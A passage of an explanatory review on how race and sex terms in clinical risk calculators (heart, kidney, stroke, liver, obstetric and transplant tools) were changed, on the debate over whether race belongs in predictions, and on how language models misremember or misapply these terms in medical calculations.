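|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, white | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, Black | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| PREVENT | 4.6% | 6.2% |

The 2018 American guideline usually recommended a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, at a risk of 7.5% or more. The guideline that replaced it in March 2026 adopts PREVENT and lower cut-offs. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should recommend a statin at 5% or more and may reasonably offer one at 3% to 5% after a discussion. For the Black woman in the table, a statin therefore changes from recommended to optional. The white woman was below the old cut-off,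 and a statin is now an option for her too. If a clerk recorded either woman as a man, her calculated risk would be 6.2% and the guideline would recommend the drug.

### Why the cut-offs had to move with the equation

PREVENT's risk estimates are roughly half the old ones, so using it with the old cut-off would have removed millions of people from treatment. Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, estimated that 14.3 million adults would lose eligibility for statins and a smaller number for blood pressure drugs. They estimated that these losses together could cause 107,000 extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) gives two reasons for the new cut-offs. About as many adults have a risk of 3% or more under PREVENT as had a risk of 5% or more under the old estimates, and in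 trials statins did more good than harm at event rates of 3% and above.

Two studies disagree about the net result:

| Study | People studied | Eligible before | Eligible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* | 2,747 adults aged 30–79 in a national survey | 39.8% | 54.3% |
| Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* | 6,098 adults aged 45–84 when they joined a long-running study | 55.2% | 50.4% |

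Murphy and colleagues checked only whether each person's ten-year risk passed the cut-off, which was 7.5% for the old equations and 5% for PREVENT. This isolates the effect of changing the equation and cut-off. Spitz and colleagues applied the whole guideline, which also covers people in their thirties, uses 30-year risk for younger adults and adds chronic kidney disease as a reason to treat. Their estimate is closer to what doctors will do, and it suggests that 11.2 million more adults now qualify for treatment.

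Lowering the PREVENT cut-off for everyone does not restore the old balance in statin eligibility between racial groups. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, calculated risk with both PREVENT and the old equations for 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville. Among those not taking a statin, using PREVENT with the existing 7.5% cut-off reduced eligibility by 78%, with little difference by race. At a 3% cut-off, eligibility rose by 33% for white patients and fell by 5% for Black patients. The old equations had assigned Black patients higher risks on average, so removing race lowered their scores the most. Including the deprivation index narrowed the gap slightly, because it lowered scores only for non-Black patients.

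The national survey suggests the same. Black adults made up 10% of the people Spitz and colleagues studied, 9% of those who gained eligibility and 16% of those who lost it. Only 80 participants lost eligibility, so the 16% figure could easily be off by half.

Whether Black patients have lost treatment they need depends on their true risk. Murphy and colleagues checked this for the group as a whole, using ten years of follow-up. The old equations predicted far too many events. In each risk category, the observed number was 50% to 64% of the prediction, compared with 81% to 115% for PREVENT. The old equations and PREVENT ranked people by risk about equally well. Among the 506 people who no longer qualified for a statin, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke, a rate almost exactly at the new cut-off. Most of the 506 would still fall in the range where a doctor can offer the drug.

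Evidence on PREVENT's performance in particular groups is mixed. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same long-running study in which PREVENT underestimated risk in white, Black and Hispanic participants. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, found that PREVENT did better than the old equations in every racial and ethnic group among 361,778 Californian patients. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* reports good results overall in 542,848 adults, but also differences between Asian groups that a single "Asian" category would hide.

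The move to PREVENT began with the 2025 American hypertension guideline, which adopted it with a recalibrated cut-off. Spitz and colleagues report that the number of people eligible for drugs hardly changed.

### The HELIUS study: a kidney equation inside a heart score

Heart scores that include kidney function depend on which kidney equation is used. Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation*, tested how much that choice matters with data from HELIUS, a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam of Dutch, Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin. They used SCORE2, the European counterpart of PREVENT. SCORE2 has separate equations for men and women, no race term, and an add-on that raises the predicted risk for people with kidney disease.

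Switching from CKD-EPI 2009 with its race coefficient to CKD-EPI 2021 lowered the average eGFR by 11 units in participants of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin. It changed the share with an eGFR below 60:

| Origin | CKD-EPI 2009 with race coefficient | CKD-EPI 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghanaian | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| African Surinamese | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| All others | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Switching from the 2009 to the 2021 eGFR equation barely changed the heart scores. For Ghanaian participants aged 50 to 69, the median ten-year risk with the eGFR add-on was 1.67% using the older equation and 1.68% using the newer one. Huisman and colleagues conclude that the equations are clinically interchangeable.

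That conclusion is too strong. The eGFR add-on affects only people with an eGFR below 60, who made up less than 3% of each group, so the median could hardly have changed whichever equation was better. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) makes a similar criticism. The participants were 44 years old on average, and a drop of about 10 units does not matter at an eGFR of 85 but can change a diagnosis near 60. Almost all the agreement on who had kidney disease came from urine albumin, which neither equation affects. The study recorded no heart attacks or deaths, so it cannot show which equation predicts them better. It does show that changing the equation is unlikely to alter heart treatment for many young, healthy adults.

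### The female point in the stroke score

CHA2DS2-VASc gives people with atrial fibrillation one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, an age of 65 to 74 and female sex. It gives two points each for an age of 75 or more and an earlier stroke. CHA2DS2-VA is the same score without the point for sex. Unlike the kidney and heart changes, removing that point involved no refitting, because the remaining points are whole numbers and stayed the same.

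Removing the point for female sex from the CHA2DS2-VASc score should rarely change treatment if doctors also lower the threshold for women. European guidelines before 2024 and the 2023 American guideline recommend blood thinners from a score of 2 for men and 3 for women, which cancels women's extra point. The 2024 European guideline recommends them from a CHA2DS2-VA score of 2 for everyone and says doctors should consider them at 1.

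| Patient with atrial fibrillation | CHA2DS2-VASc | CHA2DS2-VA | Advice under either system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 66, no other risk factor | 1 | 1 | Consider |
| Woman of 66, no other risk factor | 2 | 1 | Consider |
| Man of 66, high blood pressure | 2 | 2 | Recommend |
| Woman of 66, high blood pressure | 3 | 2 | Recommend |

Errors arise when someone applies one score's threshold to the other score. The woman with high blood pressure has a CHA2DS2-VA score of 2, so she would miss a recommended drug under the old threshold of 3 for women. The woman with no other risk factor has a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2. Under the new threshold of 2, she would get a firm recommendation for a drug that can cause serious bleeding, although under the guideline her doctor should only consider it.

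The evidence for the point for female sex has also weakened. In *Ischemic Stroke in Women With Atrial Fibrillation*, Teppo and colleagues (2024) followed Finnish patients diagnosed between 2007 and 2018. After adjustment for other risk factors, women had a 20% to 30% higher rate of stroke than men at the start of that period, but by the end the difference was no longer statistically significant. The reason is unclear, though better treatment of women may be part of it.

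### The sex points in the liver score

In the United States, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score largely determines who receives a liver from a deceased donor. It estimates a patient's risk of dying within about three months without a transplant, and a higher score moves the patient up the list. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, counts heavily because kidney failure predicts a worse outcome in liver disease. Women usually have less creatinine than men at the same kidney function, so the score underestimated how ill they were.

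MELD 3.0, which the transplant system adopted in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women. It also adds albumin, a blood protein made by the liver, and refits everything else:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

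Here ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The formula limits how far each test result can raise or lower the score. Take a patient with a bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dL, a sodium of 132 mmol/L, an INR of 1.5, a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and an albumin of 3.0 g/dL, all within the limits:

| Part of the score | Points |
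|---|---|
| Constant | 6.00 |
| Bilirubin | 5.01 |
| Sodium, including its interaction with bilirubin | 2.78 |
| INR | 3.69 |
| Creatinine | 2.03 |
| Albumin, including its interaction with creatinine | 0.76 |
| Total for a man | 20.27, rounded to 20 |
| Total for a woman (+1.33) | 21.60, rounded to 22 |

Rounding turns the 1.33 into two points for this woman. For about two women in three, it is worth one.

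The previous version of the score, MELD-Na, gives this patient 21, whether a man or a woman. A calculator that uses MELD 3.0 but leaves out the sex term gives the woman 20. She would be worse off than under the old formula, because the other coefficients in MELD 3.0 were refitted with the extra points for women included.

The 1.33 points that MELD 3.0 adds for women probably do not make up for the whole difference in creatinine. By CKD-EPI 2021, a 60-year-old man with the same kidney function as a woman with a creatinine of 1.2 would have a creatinine of about 1.5, which would add 2.5 points to his score. The female points cover just over half of that. The two amounts need not match, because the female points come from a model fitted to deaths on the waiting list, not to kidney function. A man who has lost muscle to liver disease also has a low creatinine, but he gets no extra points.

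In *MELD 3.0*, Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) found that their score moved a net 8.8% of the patients who died into a higher priority band. In a simulation of the whole waiting list, deaths fell only from 7,850 to 7,788. The supply of livers was the same, so a better ranking could prevent only some of the deaths.

### Birth after a caesarean

Someone who has had a caesarean can often choose between having another and attempting a vaginal birth. In 2007 an American research network published a calculator that estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. It used age, body mass index and birth history, and it lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic patients. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25, no previous vaginal birth and a first caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, it gave 75% if she was white and 60% if she was Black or Hispanic.

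A lower predicted chance of success could keep a patient from attempting a vaginal birth after a cesarean. The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) cites a survey in which about one in five nurse-midwives said that staff had used the calculator to discourage or prevent people from attempting one. The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network removed race and ethnicity from the calculator in 2021 and added a history of chronic high blood pressure. Floyd and colleagues report that the revision moved Black and Hispanic patients from predicted success rates of 35–65% to above 65%.

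### The race of a kidney donor

The Kidney Donor Risk Index estimates how likely a deceased donor's kidney is to fail after transplantation, compared with a kidney from a reference donor. American hospitals use it when deciding whether to accept an offered kidney. Until 2024, it multiplied the estimated risk by 1.20 if the donor was Black. This raised a healthy 40-year-old donor's score as much as if the donor were 52.

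The race term in the kidney donor risk index described the donor, not the recipient, so software that took race from the recipient's record would have used the wrong person's race. The term also made kidneys from Black donors look worse as a group, which could lead hospitals to turn down good ones. In October 2024 the transplant network switched to a refitted index that leaves out race and hepatitis C status but keeps donor age, height and weight.

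### Status in late 2026

| Tool | Demographic term | Change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault | 0.85 for women | Kept since 1976 | Still in use with older drug labels, though American pharmacy bodies support replacing the formula |
| CKD-EPI | Race coefficient of 1.159 | Removed by refitting, 2021 | 2021 version standard in the United States; many European laboratories use the 2009 version without the coefficient |
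| GLI lung equations | Constants for ethnic groups | Removed by refitting, 2022 | American and European lung societies recommend GLI Global; age, sex and height remain |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | Separate equations by race and sex | Replaced by PREVENT, 2023 | American guidelines use PREVENT for blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026); sex remains |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | One point for women | Removed in CHA2DS2-VA, 2024 | European guideline uses the version without the point; the 2023 American guideline keeps it |
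| MELD | 1.33 points for women | Added in MELD 3.0, 2023 | In use for American liver transplants |
| Birth calculator | Lower estimates for Black and Hispanic patients | Removed by refitting, 2021 | American obstetricians' college endorses the new version |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | 1.20 for Black donors | Removed by refitting, 2024 | In use for American kidney transplants |
| US National Cancer Institute's breast cancer risk tool | Race and ethnicity | Kept | Still an input |

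## When leaving race out of a prediction reduces bias and when it adds bias

The decisions to take race out of kidney, lung and heart tools are part of a wider dispute about whether race belongs in medical predictions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) made a prominent case for removing it, listing race-adjusted tools from across medicine and arguing that many steer attention and resources towards white patients. The American Heart Association's heart failure score, for example, adds three points for anyone who is not Black, which raises their predicted risk of dying in hospital. The association gave no reason for the adjustment. Doctors may use the score to decide whom to refer to a cardiologist, so a Black patient can seem to need less care than a non-Black patient with the same test results.

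While the cause of a racial difference is uncertain, Vyas and colleagues favour whichever practice may reduce inequality. They ask doctors to judge each tool on that basis and do not call for a blanket ban on using race.

### Testing the arguments for removal

Race is a social category, and researchers record it by different rules. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, took it from membership records, preferred language and birth certificates, and excluded multiracial patients because there were too few. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, used self-reported race. They counted anyone who chose Black as Black, but counted people as white only if they chose no other category. Inconsistent records make race a weaker predictor,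 though still a useful one. The bigger risk is that a hospital applies a race term to patients it has classified by a different rule, in which case the published accuracy figures may not hold.

Even an accurate race term can't account for mixed ancestry, because it is either on or off. CKD-EPI 2009 could give the 60-year-old woman in the earlier examples an eGFR of 49 or 57, but nothing in between. The economist Charles Manski, a leading defender of race terms, acknowledges in The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine* that racial categories miss such cases, but he still thinks they help overall.

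Critics also say that a race term presents the effects of unequal conditions as biology. Briggs (2022), in *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, calls race a proxy for many other variables, which are often more likely to be social or economic than genetic. For example, marital status and type of insurance also predicted successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, according to Vyas and colleagues, but the developers of the old calculator left both out and kept race.

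If race is a proxy, the best remedy is to measure what it stands for, though that is not always possible. The developers of UTICalc, which estimates the chance that a feverish young child has a urinary tract infection, did something close to this in 2022 when they replaced race with the child's history of infections and the length of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, report that the calculator still caught about 95% of infections and ruled out about 35% of children without one.

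The argument that race terms delay care is strongest for kidney transplants, where the old race coefficient postponed eligibility for Black patients. It does not apply to every tool, because some race terms raise a Black patient's chance of getting care.

### Colorectal cancer recurrence

Khor and colleagues tested the effect of leaving race out of a model from the start. They used data from 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. One model left out race, and another included it and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. They flagged patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more for closer follow-up. They set this threshold low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

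| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Patients without recurrence flagged, model without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
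| Patients without recurrence flagged, model with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

The model without race was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Its calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51 instead of the ideal 1, so it overestimated risk for those at low risk and underestimated it for those at high risk. Adding race brought the slope to 1.09.

Adding race did not reduce the total number of missed recurrences. Based on the percentages, each model missed roughly 34, but the model with race missed about ten more in white patients and about ten fewer in everyone else. The number missed in Black patients differed by about one.

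Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which gives credit for correct flags and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary ones. At the 5% threshold, the model without race had a slightly higher net benefit than the model with race, overall (65.4% of the maximum against 64.6%) and for Black patients (72.5% against 70.9%). For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely had a higher net benefit than using any of the models. The study therefore shows that omitting race can harm calibration, but it doesn't show that this led to worse decisions for Black patients at this threshold.

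Using race in more detail, by letting the effect of every variable differ by race or by fitting a separate model to each racial group, made the predictions less accurate, probably because some groups were small.

### Family history that doctors record less well

A race term can also correct for poor data. Zink and colleagues predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study, 69% of them Black. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than white participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but they less often reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Some Black participants with affected relatives were probably recorded as having none.

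The model without race gave everyone with a reported family history 1.26 times the odds of cancer. The model with race separated the groups. These are the odds relative to a white person with no reported family history, other things being equal:

| | No reported family history | Reported family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

For Black participants, having no recorded family history was a much weaker sign of low risk than the model without race implied. That model underestimated their risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black when Zink and colleagues left race out of the model and 74.4% when they included it. The family-history result held after they added education, income and insurance.

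Including race improves predictions on average but can mislead for individuals. If a Black patient's sister is known to have had colorectal cancer, a model that includes race adds almost nothing to her predicted risk, because family history barely predicted cancer for Black patients in the records used to train it. Better family history records would help her more than a race term.

### Separate models for kidney disease

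In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*, Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues (2025) trained separate neural networks for Black and white patients to predict whether kidney disease would worsen substantially within five years. They compared these with one pooled network that had no race input. The pooled network's average prediction was 30.7% for Black patients, whose observed rate was 34.5%, and 21.8% for white patients, whose observed rate was 18.3%. The separate networks' average predictions were within half a percentage point of the observed rate for both groups.

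At a 30% risk threshold, the separate networks flagged 61% of the Black patients who got worse, up from 52% with the pooled network, but only 33% of the white patients who got worse, down from 46%. Behmard and colleagues also report that about 64% of the patients flagged by the separate networks in each group got worse. Among patients flagged by the pooled network, 67.5% of Black patients and 58.6% of white patients got worse.

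The paper's own counts contradict that last result. The separate networks correctly flagged 510 Black patients and wrongly flagged 365, so 58% of the flagged Black patients got worse. For white patients the counts were 294 and 144, so 67% got worse. The pooled network's published error rates imply 62% for both groups, which would make it the fairer model on this measure. The paper is weak evidence for separate models, since it also gives two different rates of worsening for each group, and some of its patient records are synthetic because the researchers could not get the originals.

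### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Developers usually summarise a risk model with the C statistic, or AUC. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Khor and colleagues' study, the C statistic was 0.75 with or without race. In Zink and colleagues' study, adding race raised it only from 0.606 to 0.613 but considerably changed the make-up of the high-risk group.

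The C statistic measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model halved every Black patient's predicted risk, the ranking among Black patients would stay the same, but many of them would fall below the treatment threshold. Khor and colleagues' model without race had its highest C statistic (0.79) but its worst calibration among Black patients.

*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) reports that, at Stanford's hospitals, the CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score ranked Hispanic patients by risk more accurately than it ranked any other group. But the 2014 American guideline recommended blood thinners for scores of 2 or higher, and 3.3% of the Hispanic patients below that threshold had a stroke, the highest rate of any group. Those with a score of 1 had an unexpectedly high risk.

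Developers seldom look for such errors. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness metric.

### The decision-theory argument

Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argued that removing race would harm patients of all races. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, gave a proof. Suppose a doctor must choose treatment A or B for patients with identical test results. Without race, the doctor picks whichever treatment is better on average for all of them. With race, the doctor can pick the better treatment for each group. The doctor could still give everyone the same treatment, so the extra information cannot make the average result worse:

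average over groups of max(benefit of A, benefit of B) ≥ max(average benefit of A, average benefit of B)

The gain equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average improvement, so it can be zero, and it depends heavily on the treatment threshold.

Suppose two groups of 5,000 people have the same test results, but the true risk of disease is 4% in one group and 8% in the other. A model that leaves out group predicts a 6% risk for everyone. If treating someone who would get the disease has a benefit of 1 unit, and treating anyone has a harm of t units, then treatment is worthwhile when a person's risk exceeds the threshold t.

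| Threshold | Treated without the group term | Treated with it | Units gained with it | Who loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Everyone | Everyone | 0 | Nobody |
| 5% | Everyone | Higher-risk group | 50 | Lower-risk group, treated unnecessarily |
| 7% | Nobody | Higher-risk group | 50 | Higher-risk group, left untreated |
| 10% | Nobody | Nobody | 0 | Nobody |

The same miscalibrated model can harm one group, the other, or neither, depending on the treatment threshold. A group is harmed only if its treatment changes, so the proof does not establish that removing race harms patients of all races.

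The proof also assumes that doctors know the true risks. Real estimates for small groups are noisy, which is why Khor and colleagues' most detailed models did worse than their simple ones. It further assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters, which is often false when the outcome reflects how doctors treated people. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* examines models that predict whether emergency patients will be admitted. Doctors decide on admission, so a race term can reproduce unequal decisions. The paper suggests using race to check such models for bias instead of as an input.

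Other critics object to what the proof leaves out. One told The EDU Ledger that using race in medicine "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real". Manski and colleagues reply that society should address the causes of unequal health earlier, through prevention and social policy, but that doctors should still use the best available prediction for each patient. Manski and his co-author John Mullahy also regard race terms as temporary, until researchers can measure factors such as pollution directly. Both sides would prefer better variables, so they disagree mainly about what to do until those exist, which depends partly on how much patients lose when predictions leave out race.

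### How much the decision changes

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated this loss for three existing tools. They averaged each tool's predictions over race to create a version without it, then compared the treatment decisions from the two versions. Net benefit is per 10,000 people, in the same units as the example above.

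| Disease | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race | Added by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The versions without race were badly miscalibrated for some groups, but few people were close enough to a threshold for their treatment to change. People near a threshold had little to gain or lose from a change, because costs and benefits balance there. Even in the group that benefited most, including race added no more than 17 units per 10,000 people.

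These estimates assume that the original tools were accurate. That is doubtful for the heart tool, the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimated risk in later data. The comparison also assumes that treatment is worth the same to everyone.

The loss from leaving race out is larger when care is scarce, as it is with donor organs. If, hypothetically, only people with a heart risk above 12% could get a statin, the threshold would be above the point where the drug's benefits and drawbacks balance, and someone refused at 11% would lose a worthwhile treatment. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533.

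Removing race from a prediction can change many decisions while barely changing the average outcome, as it did with UTICalc. Anderson and colleagues compared the versions with and without race in 292 children. Removing race changed the recommendation on whether to take a urine sample by catheter for 77 of them. Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and seven lost one. Among the other children, eight gained one and 35 lost one. Expected benefit was almost identical, at 0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without. The sample was small, and the researchers based the value of each outcome on its cost in dollars, so the result doesn't rule out a difference in children's health.

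Equalising the share of each group that gets care is not a good alternative. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues calculate that to recommend lung cancer screening at the same rate in every group, doctors would have to lower the 2% risk threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic patients and raise it to about 2.6% for Black patients. Some Black patients who would benefit would then miss screening, while low-risk Asian and Hispanic patients would have unnecessary scans.

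### Whether a high score brings care or withholds it

In *Predictably unequal* (2020), Paulus and Kent separate predictions where one direction is always better for the person, such as a place in the queue for a donor organ, from those that help patients choose what is best for them, such as whether to take a statin. They consider race much more objectionable in the first kind. Even in the second, a score can open or close access to care:

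| Tool | Effect of the race term on Black patients' scores | What a high score may bring | Possible effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure score | Lower | Cardiology referral | Less specialist care |
| STONE score for kidney stones | Lower | More thorough tests | Missed stones |
| Surgeons' heart operation calculator | Higher (0.586% risk of death against 0.492% for a low-risk white patient) | Advice against surgery | Fewer operations |
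| Zink and colleagues' cancer model | Higher | Screening | More screening |

Removing race would tend to increase Black patients' access to care with the first three tools and reduce it with the last. But more care is not always better, because if the surgical calculator is accurate, removing race would hide a real risk from patients.

Including race can also have the opposite effect on a group's predicted risk when a model predicts a different outcome. The National Cancer Institute's breast cancer tool gives Black women lower risks than white women, which Vyas and colleagues fear may discourage screening. Black women in the United States are less likely than white women to get breast cancer but 40% more likely to die of it. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* studied a model that predicts advanced cancer instead. With race included, the model identified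 more of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who did.

Horsfall and colleagues report that a 2024 US federal review concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend on the clinical context. They also describe a US panel of 14 experts and stakeholders that advised against removing race without checking the effect on each tool.

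### Whether the same reasoning applies to sex

Manski and colleagues' proof covers any variable that helps predict illness, so it supports including sex in an equation as much as including race. Some objections to using race also apply to sex, since the recorded category fits some people badly and a difference between men and women may partly reflect how doctors treat them.

The evidence for including sex is often stronger than for including race. In creatinine equations, the sex difference is known to come mainly from differences in muscle mass, whereas the race difference was not found in patients from Congo and Ivory Coast. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that variables such as age and sex can be too important to diagnosis and treatment to leave out of a model. It describes race as harder to handle because race can reflect bias in care as well as real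 differences between groups.

Leaving sex out can also deprive patients of care. The Stanford study examined the older MELD liver score, which omitted sex. Among patients whose scores were too low for a realistic chance of a transplant, 2.07% of women died, compared with 1.21% of men. The confidence intervals overlap, so this alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the reason MELD 3.0 adds points for women.

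Sex terms can also become outdated, as the female point in the stroke score did, but some are hard to replace. UTICalc's developers kept sex when they removed race. Its sex term puts girls and uncircumcised boys in one category, an anatomical distinction that no blood test could replace.

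## How language models drop or misapply demographic terms

A web calculator applies the terms its programmers put into it, whereas a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no fixed formula and generates text from patterns in its training data. A doctor who pastes in a patient note and asks for a creatinine clearance therefore depends on the model for both the equation and the arithmetic. The answer may omit the female multiplier in Cockcroft–Gault or include the race coefficient that American kidney specialists withdrew in 2021.

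### The steps of a calculation

Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, divide a medical calculation into recalling the formula, extracting the patient's details from the record and doing the arithmetic. Treating the choice of formula as a separate step helps with demographic terms, because two versions of one equation may differ mainly in how they handle sex or race.

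| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the formula and its version | An old version brings back a withdrawn term or lacks a new one | CKD-EPI 2009 with its race coefficient |
| Recall the terms | The model omits a multiplier or gets its value wrong | Cockcroft–Gault without the 0.85 for women |
| Read the patient's details | The model misses a detail or fills a gap with a guess | A note that never mentions sex, treated as a man's |
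| Do the arithmetic | The model states the right term but does not use it | Female constants in the formula, male ones in the calculation |

Faulty recall seems to cause the most errors. Mao and colleagues found that errors of medical knowledge made up the majority of failures when models were given no rules or examples. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reached a similar result with MedCalc-Bench, a widely used set of patient notes, each paired with a calculation. Putting the formula in the prompt raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points, compared with 5 to 13 for better arithmetic and 3 to 5 for better reading of the note. Those figures cover 55 calculators, many of which have no demographic term, so they show where medical calculations fail in general.

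### Outdated versions

Krohn-Grimberghe lists conflicts between versions of an equation as one of three main causes of wrong answers when language models work from memory, with CKD-EPI 2009 against 2021 and MELD against MELD 3.0 as examples. Using the 2009 CKD-EPI equation matters most for Black patients, because it brings back the race coefficient that the 2021 version removed.

An older liver score lacks the points added for female sex, so it would score the woman in the earlier liver example one point lower. A doctor could easily miss this mistake or a mix-up between the two kidney equations, because the numbers are plausible and people call both kidney equations "CKD-EPI".

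### Forgotten and misremembered multipliers

*Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) prints two faulty programs that a model wrote for the MDRD equation. One uses 0.942 as the female multiplier instead of 0.742, and the other has no female multiplier. The patient is a 73-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, so both programs still give the right answer, 50. For a woman of the same age with the same blood test, they would not:

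| Female multiplier in the program | Her eGFR | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.742 (correct) | 37 | G3b |
| 0.942 | 47 | G3a |
| None | 50 | G3a |

The paper classes omitting the multiplier as a substantial error and seems to class using the wrong value as a minor one, although for a woman the two errors do almost equal harm.

The multipliers for female sex are easy to confuse because they differ between equations. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* compares five kidney equations, whose multipliers range from 0.712 in a Thai equation to 1.018 in CKD-EPI 2009. Using the 0.85 from Cockcroft–Gault in MDRD would raise a woman's result by 15%. The medical literature that models learn from also contains mistakes, and this paper misprints the Cockcroft–Gault factor as 0.085. A program that copied it would give women a tenth of their correct clearance.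 A doctor would probably notice that, but a result that is 27% too high, as when 0.942 replaces MDRD's 0.742, looks normal.

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, write a short program for each MedCalc-Bench case. When the prompt included the formula and the patient's values, the programs were right in all 100 runs for each equation, MDRD and CKD-EPI. When it included neither, they were wrong in 90 of the 100 runs for each. Each set of 100 runs covered only 20 cases, repeated five times.

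The test also removed the formula and the patient's values together, so it can't separate errors in recalling the formula from errors in reading the values. The study comes closer with another comparison, in which the model had the patient's values in both conditions and did the arithmetic itself. Adding the formula raised its accuracy across all 55 calculators from 50% to 83%, though a little of that gain may have come from seeing more of the note in the second condition.

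Language models are especially prone to leaving out rules that apply to few patients. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), a model drafted step-by-step procedures for medical calculators from 20 worked cases each. Its draft for the MELD liver score left out a rule for patients on dialysis, which came up in two of the 20 cases, and another rule that came up in none. An expert had to add both from a reference page. The paper also describes Cockcroft–Gault as more complex than it looks, because the choice of which body weight to use depends on the patient's body mass index.

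### Misread details and the wrong branch

The inputs to a kidney equation are usually easy to find in a note. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that reading errors mainly affect scores that call for clinical judgement. In one case, the model did not infer high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. In the paper's Cockcroft–Gault example, the model calculated the correct result for an 87-year-old man whose note gives every value.

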